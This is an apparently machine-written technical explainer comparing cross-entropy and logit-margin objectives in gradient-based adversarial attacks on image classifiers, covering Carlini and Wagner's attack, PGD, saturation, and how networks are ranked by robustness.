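# Adversarial attacks on logits and attacks on the training loss: Carlini and Wagner's formulation and what it changes

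## Logits, the training loss and two ways of posing an attack

An adversarial attack on a classifier searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers use these attacks, most often on images, to measure how robust a neural network is. Most attacks use gradients: the attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect a quantity computed from the network's output, then adjusts the pixels to make an error more likely. Many attacks use the training loss as this quantity, which is what training minimized. Others follow a proposal by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner and use the difference between the network's raw scores for two classes.

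These two kinds of attack can give opposite results on the same network. Earlier attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against defensive distillation, a training procedure meant to make networks robust. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked networks trained this way and found an adversarial example for every image. Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it, whereas a failed attack doesn't show that none exist, so the distilled networks were not robust. This doesn't explain why one attack found adversarial examples using the network's gradients while another, using gradients of the same network, found almost none.

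### A digit classifier and its scores

Carlini and Wagner trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. The network passes these values through four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. It classifies 99.5% of the digits correctly.

Those ten numbers are the logits, $z_0$ to $z_9$, and the network's answer is the digit with the largest one. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

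$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose an image of a 7 produces a logit of 9 for "7", 6 for "1", 4 for "9" and 0 for each of the other digits. The softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.946 for "7", 0.047 for "1" and 0.006 for "9".

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the log of the probability given to the correct class $y$. In terms of logits it is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

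which comes to about 0.056 for this image. The logit margin is simpler. It is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, here 6 − 9 = −3. It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. Cross-entropy has no such dividing line. With ten classes, a value below $\log 2$ guarantees a correct answer and a value above $\log 10$ guarantees a wrong one, but in between the outcome depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability.

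An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ close to $x$ that the network misclassifies. The attacks discussed here are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the architecture and every weight and can therefore compute exact gradients. Carlini and Wagner argue that this assumption is realistic because an attacker without access can train a substitute network and use its adversarial examples against the original.

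In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, such as 1 for an image of a 7. An untargeted attack on the same image accepts any digit but 7. The attacker can also run a targeted attack for each of the nine wrong digits and use the result closest to the original image as the untargeted result. Carlini and Wagner regard a single untargeted run as a faster but often less accurate substitute for those nine runs. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) observes that when any error counts, the target only guides the search, so a run that aims for a 1 and produces a 9 still succeeds.

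Three measures of closeness are in common use. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. They rank perturbations differently. Altering four pixels of the digit by 0.5 each gives an L0 of 4, an L2 of 1 and an L∞ of 0.5. Altering all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 1.4 and an L∞ of 0.05. Carlini and Wagner do not argue that any one norm is best, and they note that none matches human perception perfectly.

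### Two problems

An attacker wants an error and wants the change to be small, and these goals pull against each other. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, sort gradient-based attacks by which of the two goals becomes a constraint. A fixed-budget attack limits the size and maximises a loss $L$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

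A minimum-norm attack insists on the error and minimises the size, with $C(x)$ standing for the class that the network assigns:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

For a targeted attack on class $t$, the second problem requires $C(x+\delta) = t$, and the first minimises the loss measured against $t$.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, and the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image. Any error in either result overstates the network's robustness, because the distance that an attack finds is never shorter than the true minimum, and a stronger attack can only lower the robust accuracy.

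The fast gradient sign method is the cheapest way to attempt the fixed-budget problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define it in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $J$ is the cost used to train the network and $\theta$ its weights. Every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. (The targeted version subtracts the gradient of the loss for $t$.) The reasoning behind it is linear. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels with weights of average size $m$, then shifting each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. No pixel has moved by more than $\varepsilon$, yet with 784 pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the score has shifted by 196 times the average weight. Goodfellow and colleagues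 treat a neural network as close enough to linear for this to work, and on MNIST at that budget it mostly did. A shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A maxout network, a deeper model, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step and corrects it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

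$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest allowed point after each step. For an L∞ budget, $\Pi$ clips each pixel's change to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The fast gradient sign method is the one-step case.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget for each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). For each image, the runs ended at very similar values of the loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better maxima, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. The loss in this experiment was cross-entropy, so the results are good evidence that PGD maximises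 cross-entropy about as well as gradient-based methods can. They don't show that the point of highest cross-entropy is also the point most likely to be misclassified.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes cross-entropy as being at its maximum when the network predicts any incorrect label with maximal confidence. This holds when the perturbation budget is large enough to reach such a prediction, but it can fail within a tight budget, as a three-class example in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows. The classifier in that example has two inputs and the logits $(-x_2,\, -x_1,\, x_1)$. At the starting point $(0, -1)$, the logits are $(1, 0, 0)$, so the classifier correctly predicts the first class. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

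The move that maximises cross-entropy is $(0,\, 0.8)$. It changes the logits to $(0.2, 0, 0)$, so the first class, which is the correct one, still has the largest logit. A move that maximises the margin adds about 0.57 to each coordinate and changes the logits to roughly $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$, so the third class has the largest. After the first move, the correct class has a probability of 0.38 and its two rivals have 0.31 each. After the second, the correct class has 0.40 and the third class has 0.45. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is higher after the first move, even though only the second causes an error.

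Both moves are exact maxima, so the failure does not come from a weak optimiser. The example is constructed and leaves open how often real networks have this geometry, but it shows that even a perfect search on the training loss can miss an adversarial example within the budget.

### From a constraint to a penalty

The minimum-norm problem has a difficulty of its own. An image either satisfies $C(x+\delta) \neq y$ or does not, and a small step that leaves the class unchanged leaves the constraint unchanged too. There is no slope for gradient descent to follow. The standard remedy replaces the constraint with a smooth term $\ell$ that falls as the network moves towards the desired error, and adds it to the size:

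$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\| + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ sets the weight of the error term relative to the distance term. If $c$ is too small, any change to the image increases the distance term more than it reduces the weighted error term, and the image is still classified as a 7. If $c$ is too large, the distance term has little influence on the search. So the attack tries several values of $c$ and keeps the smallest perturbation that works.

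The first instance is as old as the term "adversarial example" itself. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the closest image to $x$ that a network would assign to a chosen class $l$. They approximated it by minimising

$$c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\, l)$$

over perturbations $r$ that keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, which uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the function it minimises, and the attack has taken its name. The loss is the classifier's own. Carlini and Wagner restate the method with squared L2 distance as the size term and cross-entropy as a common choice of loss, and that is the form in which later writers usually discuss it. For a convex loss, Szegedy and colleagues note, the penalty method would give the exact answer; for a neural network it gives an approximation.

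The constant $c$ is easy to misread when comparing the papers because it multiplies different terms. Szegedy and colleagues multiply the size of the perturbation by $c$, so raising $c$ shrinks the perturbation. In their own attack, Carlini and Wagner put $c$ on the misclassification term, as in the general formula above, and raising it gives more weight to causing the error.

The L-BFGS attack worked well on the networks of its time. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, it reduced accuracy on the training images to zero with an average root-mean-square distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or an L2 distance of about 1.6 over the whole image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors on the same network.

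### What it means to ignore the training loss

The L-BFGS attack uses the training loss, cross-entropy, to search for the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's attack also searches for the smallest perturbation, but replaces cross-entropy with a gap between logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, instead fix the perturbation budget and run PGD on the logit margin, which they call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner.

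| | Fixed budget ε | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Fast gradient sign method, PGD as usually run | L-BFGS attack |
| Logit margin | PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | Carlini and Wagner's attack |

An attack in the bottom row ignores the training loss only in a narrow sense. It still differentiates the trained network, layer by layer, from the logits back to the pixels. By the chain rule, any loss that depends on the logits has the gradient

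$$\nabla_x L = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The terms $\nabla_x z_i$ describe how each logit responds to each pixel. They depend only on the network and the image, so they are the same for every attack. The loss determines only the weights $\partial L / \partial z_i$ that combine them. A training-loss attack computes those weights by differentiating through the softmax and the cross-entropy, while a logit attack uses neither function.

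PGD can be used with different losses. *TsallisPGD* (2026), a paper on attacking networks that label every pixel of an image, calls cross-entropy a natural choice because it mirrors training, but replaces it because PGD on cross-entropy has difficulty changing the labels of pixels that the network classifies with high confidence. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025), which studies hostile participants who manipulate the outputs that an aggregator combines, runs PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss because it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy.

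Any attack therefore bundles four choices:

1. the term that stands for misclassification, such as cross-entropy or the logit margin;
2. the control of size, by a fixed budget or by a penalty and a search over $c$;
3. the norm;
4. the optimiser and its targeting, which covers the step rule, the number of steps and restarts, and whether the run aims at one class or at any.

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues describe it, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack differ in four ways. PGD takes signed gradient steps to increase the cross-entropy, with no target class, and stays inside an L∞ budget. The L2 attack aims for a chosen class and uses Adam, a variant of gradient descent with adaptive step sizes, to minimise a logit gap plus an L2 penalty. If the L2 attack breaks a network that withstood PGD, the change of loss is one of four possible reasons.

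Published experiments sometimes vary one of these choices and often vary several together. Only a comparison that holds the other three fixed can show that the loss caused the difference in results. Carlini and Wagner report one such comparison on the distilled networks. The L-BFGS attack failed with cross-entropy as its objective, but it no longer failed when they kept the L-BFGS search and substituted their own objective.

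## How the gradient of cross-entropy differs from that of a logit gap

The loss affects an attack's gradient only through the weights $\partial L/\partial z_i$, so comparing two losses comes down to comparing two sets of weights. For cross-entropy, $-z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the derivative with respect to the logit of a wrong class $i$ is the probability $p_i$ of that class. The derivative with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$. Together they give the gradient in the form that Croce and Hein use:

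$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities add up to one, so $p_y - 1$ is minus the total probability of the wrong classes. Sharing out the correct logit's term among them gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y) = (1-p_y)\sum_{i\neq y} q_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}$$

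Each bracket is the gradient of the gap between one wrong class's logit and the correct class's logit. The shares $q_i$ add up to one, so the last sum is a weighted average of these gradients. The gradient of the logit margin is a single bracket, $\nabla_x z_m - \nabla_x z_y$, where $m$ is the wrong class with the largest logit.

The two gradients differ in length by the factor $1-p_y$, which depends on how far the correct class leads. They also differ in direction, because cross-entropy mixes in the other wrong classes. Wrong class $i$ has weight $q_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$ in this mix. The correct logit cancels out of $q_i$, so the mix depends only on the gaps among the wrong classes.

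### A classifier with two pixels

Take a linear classifier with two pixels and three classes, of which class 1 is correct. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes to the two pixels, let the logits be

$$z_1 = 2, \qquad z_2 = 1 + 40a - 10b, \qquad z_3 = 0.5 + 10a + 40b$$

The unchanged image has logits (2, 1, 0.5) and probabilities of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The gradient of the margin is that of $z_2 - z_1$, which is (40, −10). The gradient of cross-entropy is

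$$0.231 \times (40, -10) + 0.140 \times (10, 40) \approx (10.7,\ 3.3)$$

The two gradients have opposite signs at the second pixel. Raising that pixel helps class 3 more than it hurts class 2, and although class 3 is the least likely class, its probability is large enough to change the sign of the sum.

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.025 and takes one full signed step. A step on cross-entropy raises both pixels and changes the logits to (2, 1.75, 1.75), which is still a correct answer. A step on the margin raises the first pixel, lowers the second, and changes the logits to (2, 2.25, −0.25), which is an error. Further steps on cross-entropy don't help, because both components of its gradient are still positive at the corner the attack has reached. Cross-entropy is also higher at that corner than at the one with the error, 0.94 against 0.87. A PGD run that started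 near the other corner would stay near it and find the error, so random restarts would make the attack succeed in this case.

With two classes there is only one logit gap, so the cross-entropy gradient is $1-p_y$ times the margin gradient and points in the same direction at every image. Given the same start and step size, PGD with signed steps therefore follows the same path under both losses, unless a number in the calculation rounds to zero. Any advantage of the margin in a two-class problem must come from rounding or from an optimiser that uses the gradient's length.

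For more classes there is a useful way to write the relation. Define a soft margin by replacing the maximum over wrong classes with the log of a sum of exponentials:

$$s = \log\sum_{i\neq y} e^{z_i} - z_y, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = \log(1 + e^{s})$$

Cross-entropy rises whenever the soft margin $s$ rises, so maximising one maximises the other. The soft margin is never below the ordinary margin. With $K$ classes, the difference is at most $\log(K-1)$, and it reaches that value when all the wrong classes have equal logits.

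*MMA Training* (2018), which proposes a method for training networks to keep images far from the decision boundary, uses this relation to argue for cross-entropy. In its experiments, the gradient of the ordinary margin was unstable because it jumps whenever the wrong class with the highest logit changes. The soft margin is smooth and uses every logit, and its gradient is proportional to that of cross-entropy. This is a fair objection to optimising the margin, but the instability arose when updating a network's weights, whereas an attack updates pixels.

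According to Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, the same mixing lets a cross-entropy attack explore several wrong classes at once but makes it harder to focus the attack on one.

### Saturation

Suppose the classifier's constant terms change so that the original image has logits (10, 2, 0), while each pixel's effect on the logits stays the same. The wrong classes then have probabilities of 0.00034 and 0.00005, so $1-p_y$ is about 0.0004. The cross-entropy gradient shrinks to (0.0139, −0.0015), while the margin's gradient is still (40, −10).

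The gradient's small size makes no difference to PGD with an L∞ budget. The step uses only signs, so a gradient component of −0.0015 moves the second pixel as far as one of −10. An L2 version that divides the gradient by its length is unaffected too. The signs now also match those of the margin's gradient, because class 2 leads class 3 by two logits instead of half a logit and so has 88% of the wrong-class probability.

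The problem is worse for a penalty method. The untargeted version minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 - c\,\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta, y)$, and it stops where the gradient of the size term, with norm $2\|\delta\|_2$, balances the gradient of the loss term, with norm $c\,\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}\|_2$. The nearest misclassified point is at a distance of $8/\sqrt{40^2+10^2} \approx 0.194$, where the size term's gradient has norm 0.39. With the margin as the loss, the loss term's gradient has norm $41c$ all the way to the boundary, so $c = 0.01$ is enough to reach it.

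With cross-entropy and the same $c$, the push at the start is 0.00014 and the search stops after moving 0.00007. Raising $c$ to 1 only lets it reach a distance of about 0.011 before it stops. At $c = 2$, the push overcomes the pull at the start and then grows as the network's confidence falls. By the time the search reaches the boundary, the push is about a hundred times the pull, so the size term has almost no effect on the result and the search continues to the edge of the allowed pixel range.

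No fixed $c$ suits both ends of this path, because the length of the cross-entropy gradient changes by a factor of more than a thousand along it. Adam speeds up the search by taking larger steps where gradients are small, but it doesn't change the points where the gradients of the loss and distance terms cancel.

Rounding causes a separate problem. Suppose all three logits are multiplied by 20. Their order is unchanged, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image, but the logits are now (200, 40, 0). The probability of class 2 is about $e^{-160}$, or $3 \times 10^{-70}$. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. Class 3 also gets zero, $p_y$ is stored as exactly 1, and every weight in the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The signed step is then zero, so PGD never moves the image, and the image is counted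 as robust. The margin's gradient is 20 times longer than before but has the same signs, so its signed step is unchanged.

Part of the gradient disappears well before that. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17, while the probabilities of the wrong classes stay above zero until the lead is about 103. Between these two leads, code that computes the weight on $\nabla_x z_y$ as $p_y - 1$ returns zero. The computed gradient then keeps the terms that raise the wrong logits but loses the one that lowers the correct logit, so its nonzero components can have the wrong sign.

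Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse these errors more formally. They rank the classes by logit and split the gradient into terms, one for each gap between successive classes. Until the attack succeeds, the term for the top two classes has weight $1-p_y$, and this is the term an untargeted attack needs. They measure the damage as the rounding error divided by the size of this term. They bound the rounding error by $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers and set the ratio to 1 when the term underflows. By this measure, the classifier with logits (10, 2, 0) has a relative error below one part in 100,000. When the logits are 20 times larger, the term underflows and the relative error is 1.

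To fix this, they rescale the logits before the softmax so that the gap between the top two equals a chosen number, then use cross-entropy as usual. An earlier version of the method set the gap to 1, and the 2025 paper derives a value meant to minimise the error bound. They report stronger attacks with it than with plain cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Rescaling repairs the arithmetic, but it also changes the mix of wrong classes in the gradient. When the gap is rescaled to 1, both (10, 2, 0) and (200, 40, 0) become (1.25, 0.25, 0), and class 3 again has 44% of the wrong-class probability. The second pixel's sign becomes positive again, the opposite of its sign under the margin. Gains from rescaling may therefore come partly from the different mix of classes.

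Croce and Hein found saturation in another group's published CIFAR-10 network. When they ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy against it, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. They then divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which cannot change any decision, and the same attack gave a much lower robust accuracy. Since only the scale of the logits had changed, the first figure reflected that scale and was not evidence of robustness. Defensive distillation also causes this kind of saturation.

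Croce and Hein note that the margin also changes with the scale of the logits. A defender could therefore in principle hide the margin's gradient by an extreme rescaling. But this gradient shrinks only in proportion to the logits as they are scaled down, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as they grow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides one logit gap by another so that the scale cancels.

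### Aiming at a class

All of this concerns the untargeted attack, which pushes the probability of the correct class down from nearly 1. A targeted attack pushes the probability of a chosen class $t$ up from nearly 0, and the logarithm behaves very differently there. The attacker maximises $\log p_t$, and the same derivation gives

$$\nabla_x \log p_t = \sum_{i\neq t} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_i)$$

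With targeted cross-entropy, the correct class is one of the terms in the sum, and it has nearly all the weight when the network is confident. The gradient is then almost exactly $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$, with no small factor shrinking it, so targeted cross-entropy most resembles a logit gap on a confident network.

Xie and colleagues point out an identity that makes this easy to check. If the target is the leading wrong class, adding the untargeted and targeted objectives cancels the log-sum terms:

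$$-\log p_y + \log p_m = z_m - z_y$$

The two cross-entropy gradients add up to the gradient of the margin, so when one vanishes, the other equals the margin gradient. For the three-class example, the weights on the logits are as follows.

| Objective | Weights on $(z_1, z_2, z_3)$ at (10, 2, 0) | Weights at (200, 40, 0), 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | (−0.00038, 0.00034, 0.00005) | (0, 0, 0) |
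| Targeted cross-entropy, aimed at class 2 | (−0.99962, 0.99966, −0.00005) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| Logit margin | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |

The entry for targeted cross-entropy in the last column depends on how the code computes the loss. The stable method works from the logits, as $\log p_t = z_t - z_{\max} - \log\sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$, which gives −160 for class 2. Code that computes the softmax first gets a probability of zero, so the gradient of the logarithm is undefined, or zero if the code first replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. Two implementations of the same targeted attack on the same network can therefore give opposite results. The L-BFGS attack is targeted, so a large lead for the correct class does not by itself explain why the attack failed on distilled networks.

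Xie and colleagues propose using the difference in probabilities, $p_m - p_y$, as the loss. Its gradient is the untargeted cross-entropy gradient weighted by $p_y$ plus the targeted one weighted by $p_m$. On a confident network the untargeted gradient is tiny and the targeted one has a tiny weight, so this loss saturates too. They nevertheless report that it beat the other single attacks they compared on leading networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The 29 networks they took from it were all trained on adversarial examples. A loss that saturates can evidently be a good choice for networks that don't produce extreme logits, but we can learn little from these tests about networks that do.

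### When the highest loss is a correct answer

Stable arithmetic and a better step rule deal with saturation but not with the mixing of classes, which can mislead even an exact search, as in the earlier three-class example. For example, a ten-class network might classify two images, A and B, that are both within the attack's budget. For A, the correct class has a probability of 0.2 and the nine wrong classes have 0.089 each, so the network is right and the cross-entropy is 1.61. For B, the correct class has 0.45, one wrong class has 0.5, and the rest share 0.05, so the network is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. A search that maximizes cross-entropy would therefore choose A over B, even though only B is misclassified.

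An attack that maximises cross-entropy goes to A. The margin is −0.81 at A and 0.11 at B, so an attack that maximises the margin goes to B. The attacks differ because the nine-way tie at A adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to the soft margin but nothing to the ordinary margin.

The same number limits the margin of any adversarial example that a perfect search on cross-entropy can miss. If the network still answers correctly at the point of highest cross-entropy within the budget, the margin there is at most zero, so the soft margin is at most $\log(K-1)$. No other point in the budget has a higher soft margin, and the ordinary margin never exceeds the soft one. Every adversarial example that the search missed therefore has a margin of at most $\log(K-1)$, or 2.2 logits for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. This is a narrow band on a network whose logits differ by hundreds, so misalignment matters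 most for networks with modest logits, which are also the least affected by saturation.

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give a general argument against using cross-entropy in attacks. Training and attacking both replace the classification error with a smooth upper bound (cross-entropy is one up to a constant factor). This is sound in training, because lowering an upper bound limits the error. But when an attacker raises the bound, the error can stay at zero. They conclude that the trainer and the attacker should optimise different objectives.

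Their illustration is a more extreme version of A and B, in which the cross-entropy of a correct answer grows without limit as the number of classes does. They write that the bound can be arbitrarily large while the error is zero. For cross-entropy, this requires the number of classes to grow, because with $K$ classes a correct answer never has a loss above $\log K$. The three-class linear example described earlier is also in the paper, so it is not separate support for the argument.

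They propose that the attacker maximise $z_j - z_y$ over every allowed perturbation and every wrong class $j$. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error; otherwise, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The proof holds for any classifier, but it assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum. Changing the loss does not make that maximum easier to find, and gradient steps on a neural network are not guaranteed to reach it.

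Their attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), follows this method closely. It keeps a separate perturbation for each wrong class, takes gradient steps to increase that class's logit gap, and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each step. At the end it keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. Each run keeps the same target class, so it avoids the jumps in the margin's gradient that caused problems in *MMA Training*. However, BETA has to compute a gradient for each of the nine wrong classes at every step.

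Robey and colleagues tested BETA on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. For a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples, the checkpoint that did best on validation data had a robust accuracy of 45.91% under 40 steps of PGD, 43.64% under ten steps of BETA, and 44.36% under Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Across the best checkpoints from seven training methods, BETA always reduced accuracy more than 40-step PGD, by between 0.7 and 3.6 points. It was stronger than APGD on three of them and weaker on four. On the final checkpoint of the PGD-trained network, BETA was slightly weaker than PGD, leaving an accuracy of 40.21% compared with 39.45% for PGD.

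They also compared BETA with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks, on nine of the strongest published networks. With 30 steps and no restarts, BETA left the networks' robust accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did, but it ran about five times faster on average. Targeted APGD, also with 30 steps, matched BETA on one network and was stronger on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points.

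These results show that a plain optimiser on logit gaps nearly matches a much more elaborate attack, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the loss. BETA differs from PGD in its objective, but it also runs nine targeted searches of ten steps each, so it uses 90 gradients to PGD's 40. Targeted APGD already uses a loss built from logit gaps, so its near-tie with BETA doesn't test cross-entropy.

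### Ranking networks by their loss

Attacks can also be used to rank networks, for example by the loss they reach. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025, revised 2026), Le, Dao and colleagues ask which losses would rank networks in the same order as their robust error. In their setting, the attacker may shift the whole data distribution by a limited distance, and a network's score is its highest average loss under any such shift. The usual rule that no image may move by more than $\varepsilon$ is a special case.

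Their first theorem shows that the two rankings agree for every dataset, every budget and every pair of classifiers only if the loss takes one value on all correct answers for a label and a higher value on all errors, with the same difference between the two for every label. Such a loss is the classification error, apart from its units. Any loss that also measures how right or how wrong an answer is will misrank some pair of classifiers.

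The second theorem shows how badly the worst-case loss can misrank classifiers. For a broad class of losses and any positive budget, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier has no robust error, and the other errs almost everywhere but has a lower worst-case loss. The theorem requires that some correct answer has a lower loss than every error, and that some correct answer has a loss at least as high as the lowest loss among errors. Cross-entropy meets this condition because correct answers range from 0 to $\log K$ while errors start at $\log 2$. The margin and the DLR loss also meet it.

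This is consistent with what Robey and colleagues prove, because the margin does separate correct answers from errors perfectly on a single image. The failure comes from averaging over images. Suppose one network has a margin of +0.1 on nine images in ten and −10 on the tenth, wherever the attacker moves them within the budget. A second network has a margin of −0.1 on all ten. The first network's one very confident correct answer outweighs its nine errors, so its margin averages −0.91, compared with −0.1 for the second. By average margin the first looks more robust, although it is wrong on 90% of the images and the second is never wrong.

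Cross-entropy has this problem with averages. It also has a problem on single images, because a correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one. With two classes, the ranges of loss for correct and incorrect answers meet only at a single point, which is consistent with the equivalence found earlier.

The theorems prove existence using artificial classifiers that jump between fixed scores. To see whether trained networks behave this way, Le and colleagues compared one CIFAR-10 network with eight others. One of the eight had both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference network, under all three versions of the budget they tried. They also found single images on which the network with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other was right at every point tested, but they selected those images to show this effect. So the misranking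 does happen in practice, but their comparison is too small to show how often. It also relies on the perturbations their attack found, since nobody can compute the exact worst case for networks of this size.

For each image, their own attack picks the few wrong classes with the largest logits, follows the gradient of each logit gap $z_j - z_y$ until the network misclassifies the image, and then bisects back towards the boundary. The final score counts only errors, regardless of the size of the gap. When the budget limited the average squared distance over all images, this attack gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks they tested. It did less well under the usual limit for each image. On one ResNet-18, it left 58.54% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 55.54%.

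## Carlini and Wagner's test of seven objectives and their L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap by experiment. They ran the same search with seven functions that could each stand for "the network assigns this image to class $t$", and built their L2 attack on the one that gave the shortest perturbations without failing. They changed only the function between runs, keeping the norm, optimiser, targeting and control of perturbation size the same, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the loss.

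### Seven candidate objectives

Each function $f$ has to satisfy one condition: $f(x')$ is zero or below exactly when the network assigns $x'$ to the target class $t$. The attack then minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c \cdot f$. With $z$ for the logits, $p$ for the softmax probabilities and $(a)^+$ for the larger of $a$ and zero, the seven functions in the paper are

$$\begin{aligned}
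f_1 &= -\mathrm{CE}(x', t) + 1\\
f_2 &= \big(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t\big)^+\\
f_3 &= \mathrm{softplus}\big(\max_{i\neq t} p_i - p_t\big) - \log 2\\
f_4 &= (0.5 - p_t)^+\\
f_5 &= -\log(2p_t - 2)\\
f_6 &= \big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t\big)^+\\
f_7 &= \mathrm{softplus}\big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t\big) - \log 2
\end{aligned}$$

where softplus, $\log(1+e^a)$, is a smooth version of $(a)^+$. The function $f_2$ compares the target's probability with that of its strongest rival, and $f_6$ makes the same comparison with logits. The functions $f_3$ and $f_7$ differ in the same way. Either pair shows what happens when the softmax is removed and everything else stays. $f_4$ is stricter than the condition requires, because with ten classes a target can win with a probability well below 0.5.

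Carlini and Wagner cannot have run $f_1$ and $f_5$ as written. Lowering $f_1$ raises the cross-entropy of the target class, which drives the image away from the target. If the loss is instead that of the correct class, as the sentence after the formulas describes it, lowering $f_1$ does push towards an error. But $f_1 \le 0$ then only means that the correct class has a probability of at most $1/e$, or 0.37, which doesn't ensure that the target is the most probable class. The logarithm in $f_5$ is undefined for every probability, since $2p_t - 2$ is never positive. The conference version of the paper, Carlini (2017), has the same two formulas.

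The most natural correction to $f_5$ is $-\log(2p_t)$, which reaches zero at $p_t = 0.5$, the same threshold as $f_4$. This is the cross-entropy of the target class minus $\log 2$. If the code computed this, $f_5$ is also a cross-entropy objective, and the experiment supports a different conclusion.

### Valid pixels

A perturbation can push a pixel below 0 or above 1. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues uses an optimiser that accepts limits on each variable. Carlini and Wagner wanted to use other optimisers, so they tried three ways of keeping pixels in range.

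Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then clips every pixel to the interval from 0 to 1. The projection here enforces only the pixel range, with no budget $\varepsilon$. Clipping can work poorly with an optimiser that has momentum, because it changes the next step's starting point but not the accumulated momentum.

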